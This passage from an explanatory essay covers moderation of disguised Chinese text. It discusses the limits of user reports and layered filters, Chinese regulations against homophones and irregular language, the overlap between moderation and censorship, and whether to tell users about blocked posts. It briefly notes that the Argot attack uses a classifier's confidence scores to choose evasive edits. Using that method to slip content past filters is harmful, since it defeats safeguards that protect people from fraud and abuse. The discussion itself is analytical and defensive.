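User reports arrive only after someone has seen the message. That may be soon enough for an insult in a busy discussion, but a fraudulent link can cause harm within minutes, and a platform cannot recall a text message once it has arrived. People also report only what they recognise as harmful. If a group uses coded insults among its own members, the members may not object and outsiders may not notice.

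Human reviewers can use the conversation and the sender's history, which most of the filter tests left out. But they are slower than software and may disagree with one another, as the *SinoGlyphBench* annotators often did even without a platform's time pressure.

Adding layers helps most when they miss different messages. Suppose a text filter misses 40% of harmful messages and an account check misses 50%. If their errors are independent, 20% of harmful messages pass both. If the account check catches only messages that the filter also catches, 40% still get through. A fraudster who sends disguised text from an old, normal-looking account could get past both layers.

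### Rules against irregular writing

Chinese platforms and regulators have also acted against the disguises themselves. In July 2022, Weibo announced a crackdown on homophones and "misspelled" words to stop the spread of harmful information, according to a news article quoted in Language Log's *"Grass Mud Horse" and other homophonic puns threatened with extinction*. The announcement received more than 180 million views on the platform.

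On 11 October 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and the Ministry of Education started a national campaign against irregular language online. *Regulators launch campaign targeting misuse of language online* (Jiang, 2024) reports that the campaign concentrated on prominent places such as trending lists and home pages, and that its stated aim was to protect minors. The magazine article *黑话和烂梗,包围中小学生* (南风窗, 2024) quotes the official notice, which lists words with distorted sounds, forms or meanings, invented slang and memes, and misused obscure expressions. The article calls it the first national campaign of its kind.

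The government has since revised the national language law, effective 1 January 2026. Article 15 of 全国人大常委会's *中华人民共和国国家通用语言文字法* (2025) makes standard Chinese the basic language of online programmes, films and games. Under Article 17, information technology products must follow national language standards, as must websites and apps that the government runs or that provide public services. Under Article 30, authorities can order corrections and then warn or publicly criticise those who refuse.

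The law does not mention ordinary users' posts or attempts to evade filters. It also permits traditional characters in some settings, including art, publishing and teaching. A platform that banned every irregular character in comments would therefore go further than the wording of the law requires.

Banning homophones outright would change what counts as an error. 我不李姐, a playful spelling of "I don't understand", is harmless, so an abuse filter that flags it produces a false positive. Under a ban, the same flag would be correct, and the platform could report a low error rate while removing many harmless jokes.

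### Moderation and censorship

Observers disagree about what the 2024 campaign was for. Experts quoted in Radio Free Asia's *China launches crackdown on ‘unauthorized’ use of language* saw it as an attempt to curb young people's slang. The Morning's *China cracks down on ‘uncivilised’ online puns used to discuss sensitive topics* (2024) describes puns and homophones as one of the last safe ways to discuss sensitive topics in China. In *China* (2024), the writers' organisation PEN International objected that restricting wordplay undermines freedom of expression.

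There are also ordinary reasons to want clearer language. A teacher interviewed by the magazine 南风窗 keeps finding internet slang in her pupils' written work, despite repeated warnings. But the magazine also quotes Xu Mofan, a professor of Chinese, who points out that groups have always had their own coded language. According to China Digital Times, a site that follows Chinese media and censorship, many Weibo users blamed government censors and large platforms for the coded language. If they are right, stricter filters will lead people to use more of it.

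The same technique can hide an advertisement for illegal gambling, an insult or a political complaint. On Weibo, 河蟹 (héxiè, "river crab") became a protest against censorship because it sounds like 和谐 (héxié, "harmonise"), a slang term for censoring. Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues present automatically generated homophones as a tool for free speech, while Liu and colleagues treat similar substitutions as a weakness that spammers exploit.

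Defences are just as general in the types of content they can target. Liu and colleagues list malicious promotion, pornography and political content among the categories that Baidu's moderation service detects. A better way to recover disguised words could improve detection in all three. C²TU searches for whatever terms its operator puts on its list, whether insults or the names of banned subjects.

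A false negative rate depends on the same choice, because someone has to decide which texts count as harmful. Every altered post that stayed online was a miss for a Weibo censor but a success for the researchers. There is a strong case for blocking fraud and threats, which harm identifiable people, but it does not extend to criticism of a government, even if both are disguised in the same way and the same software finds them.

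Users can challenge a decision only if they know about it. In the Weibo experiment, 88 posts never became visible to other users. For 17 of them, the site displayed a message that the content violated its rules, but for the other 71 it reported that the post had been successful. A user who saw the success message had no reason to appeal.

Telling authors that their posts were blocked also gives attackers information. Argot needs the classifier's confidence scores to choose its next change, so an operator could report the decision without the scores. Honest users could still appeal. This would stop Argot's search in its original form, but not attacks designed to use only the decision.
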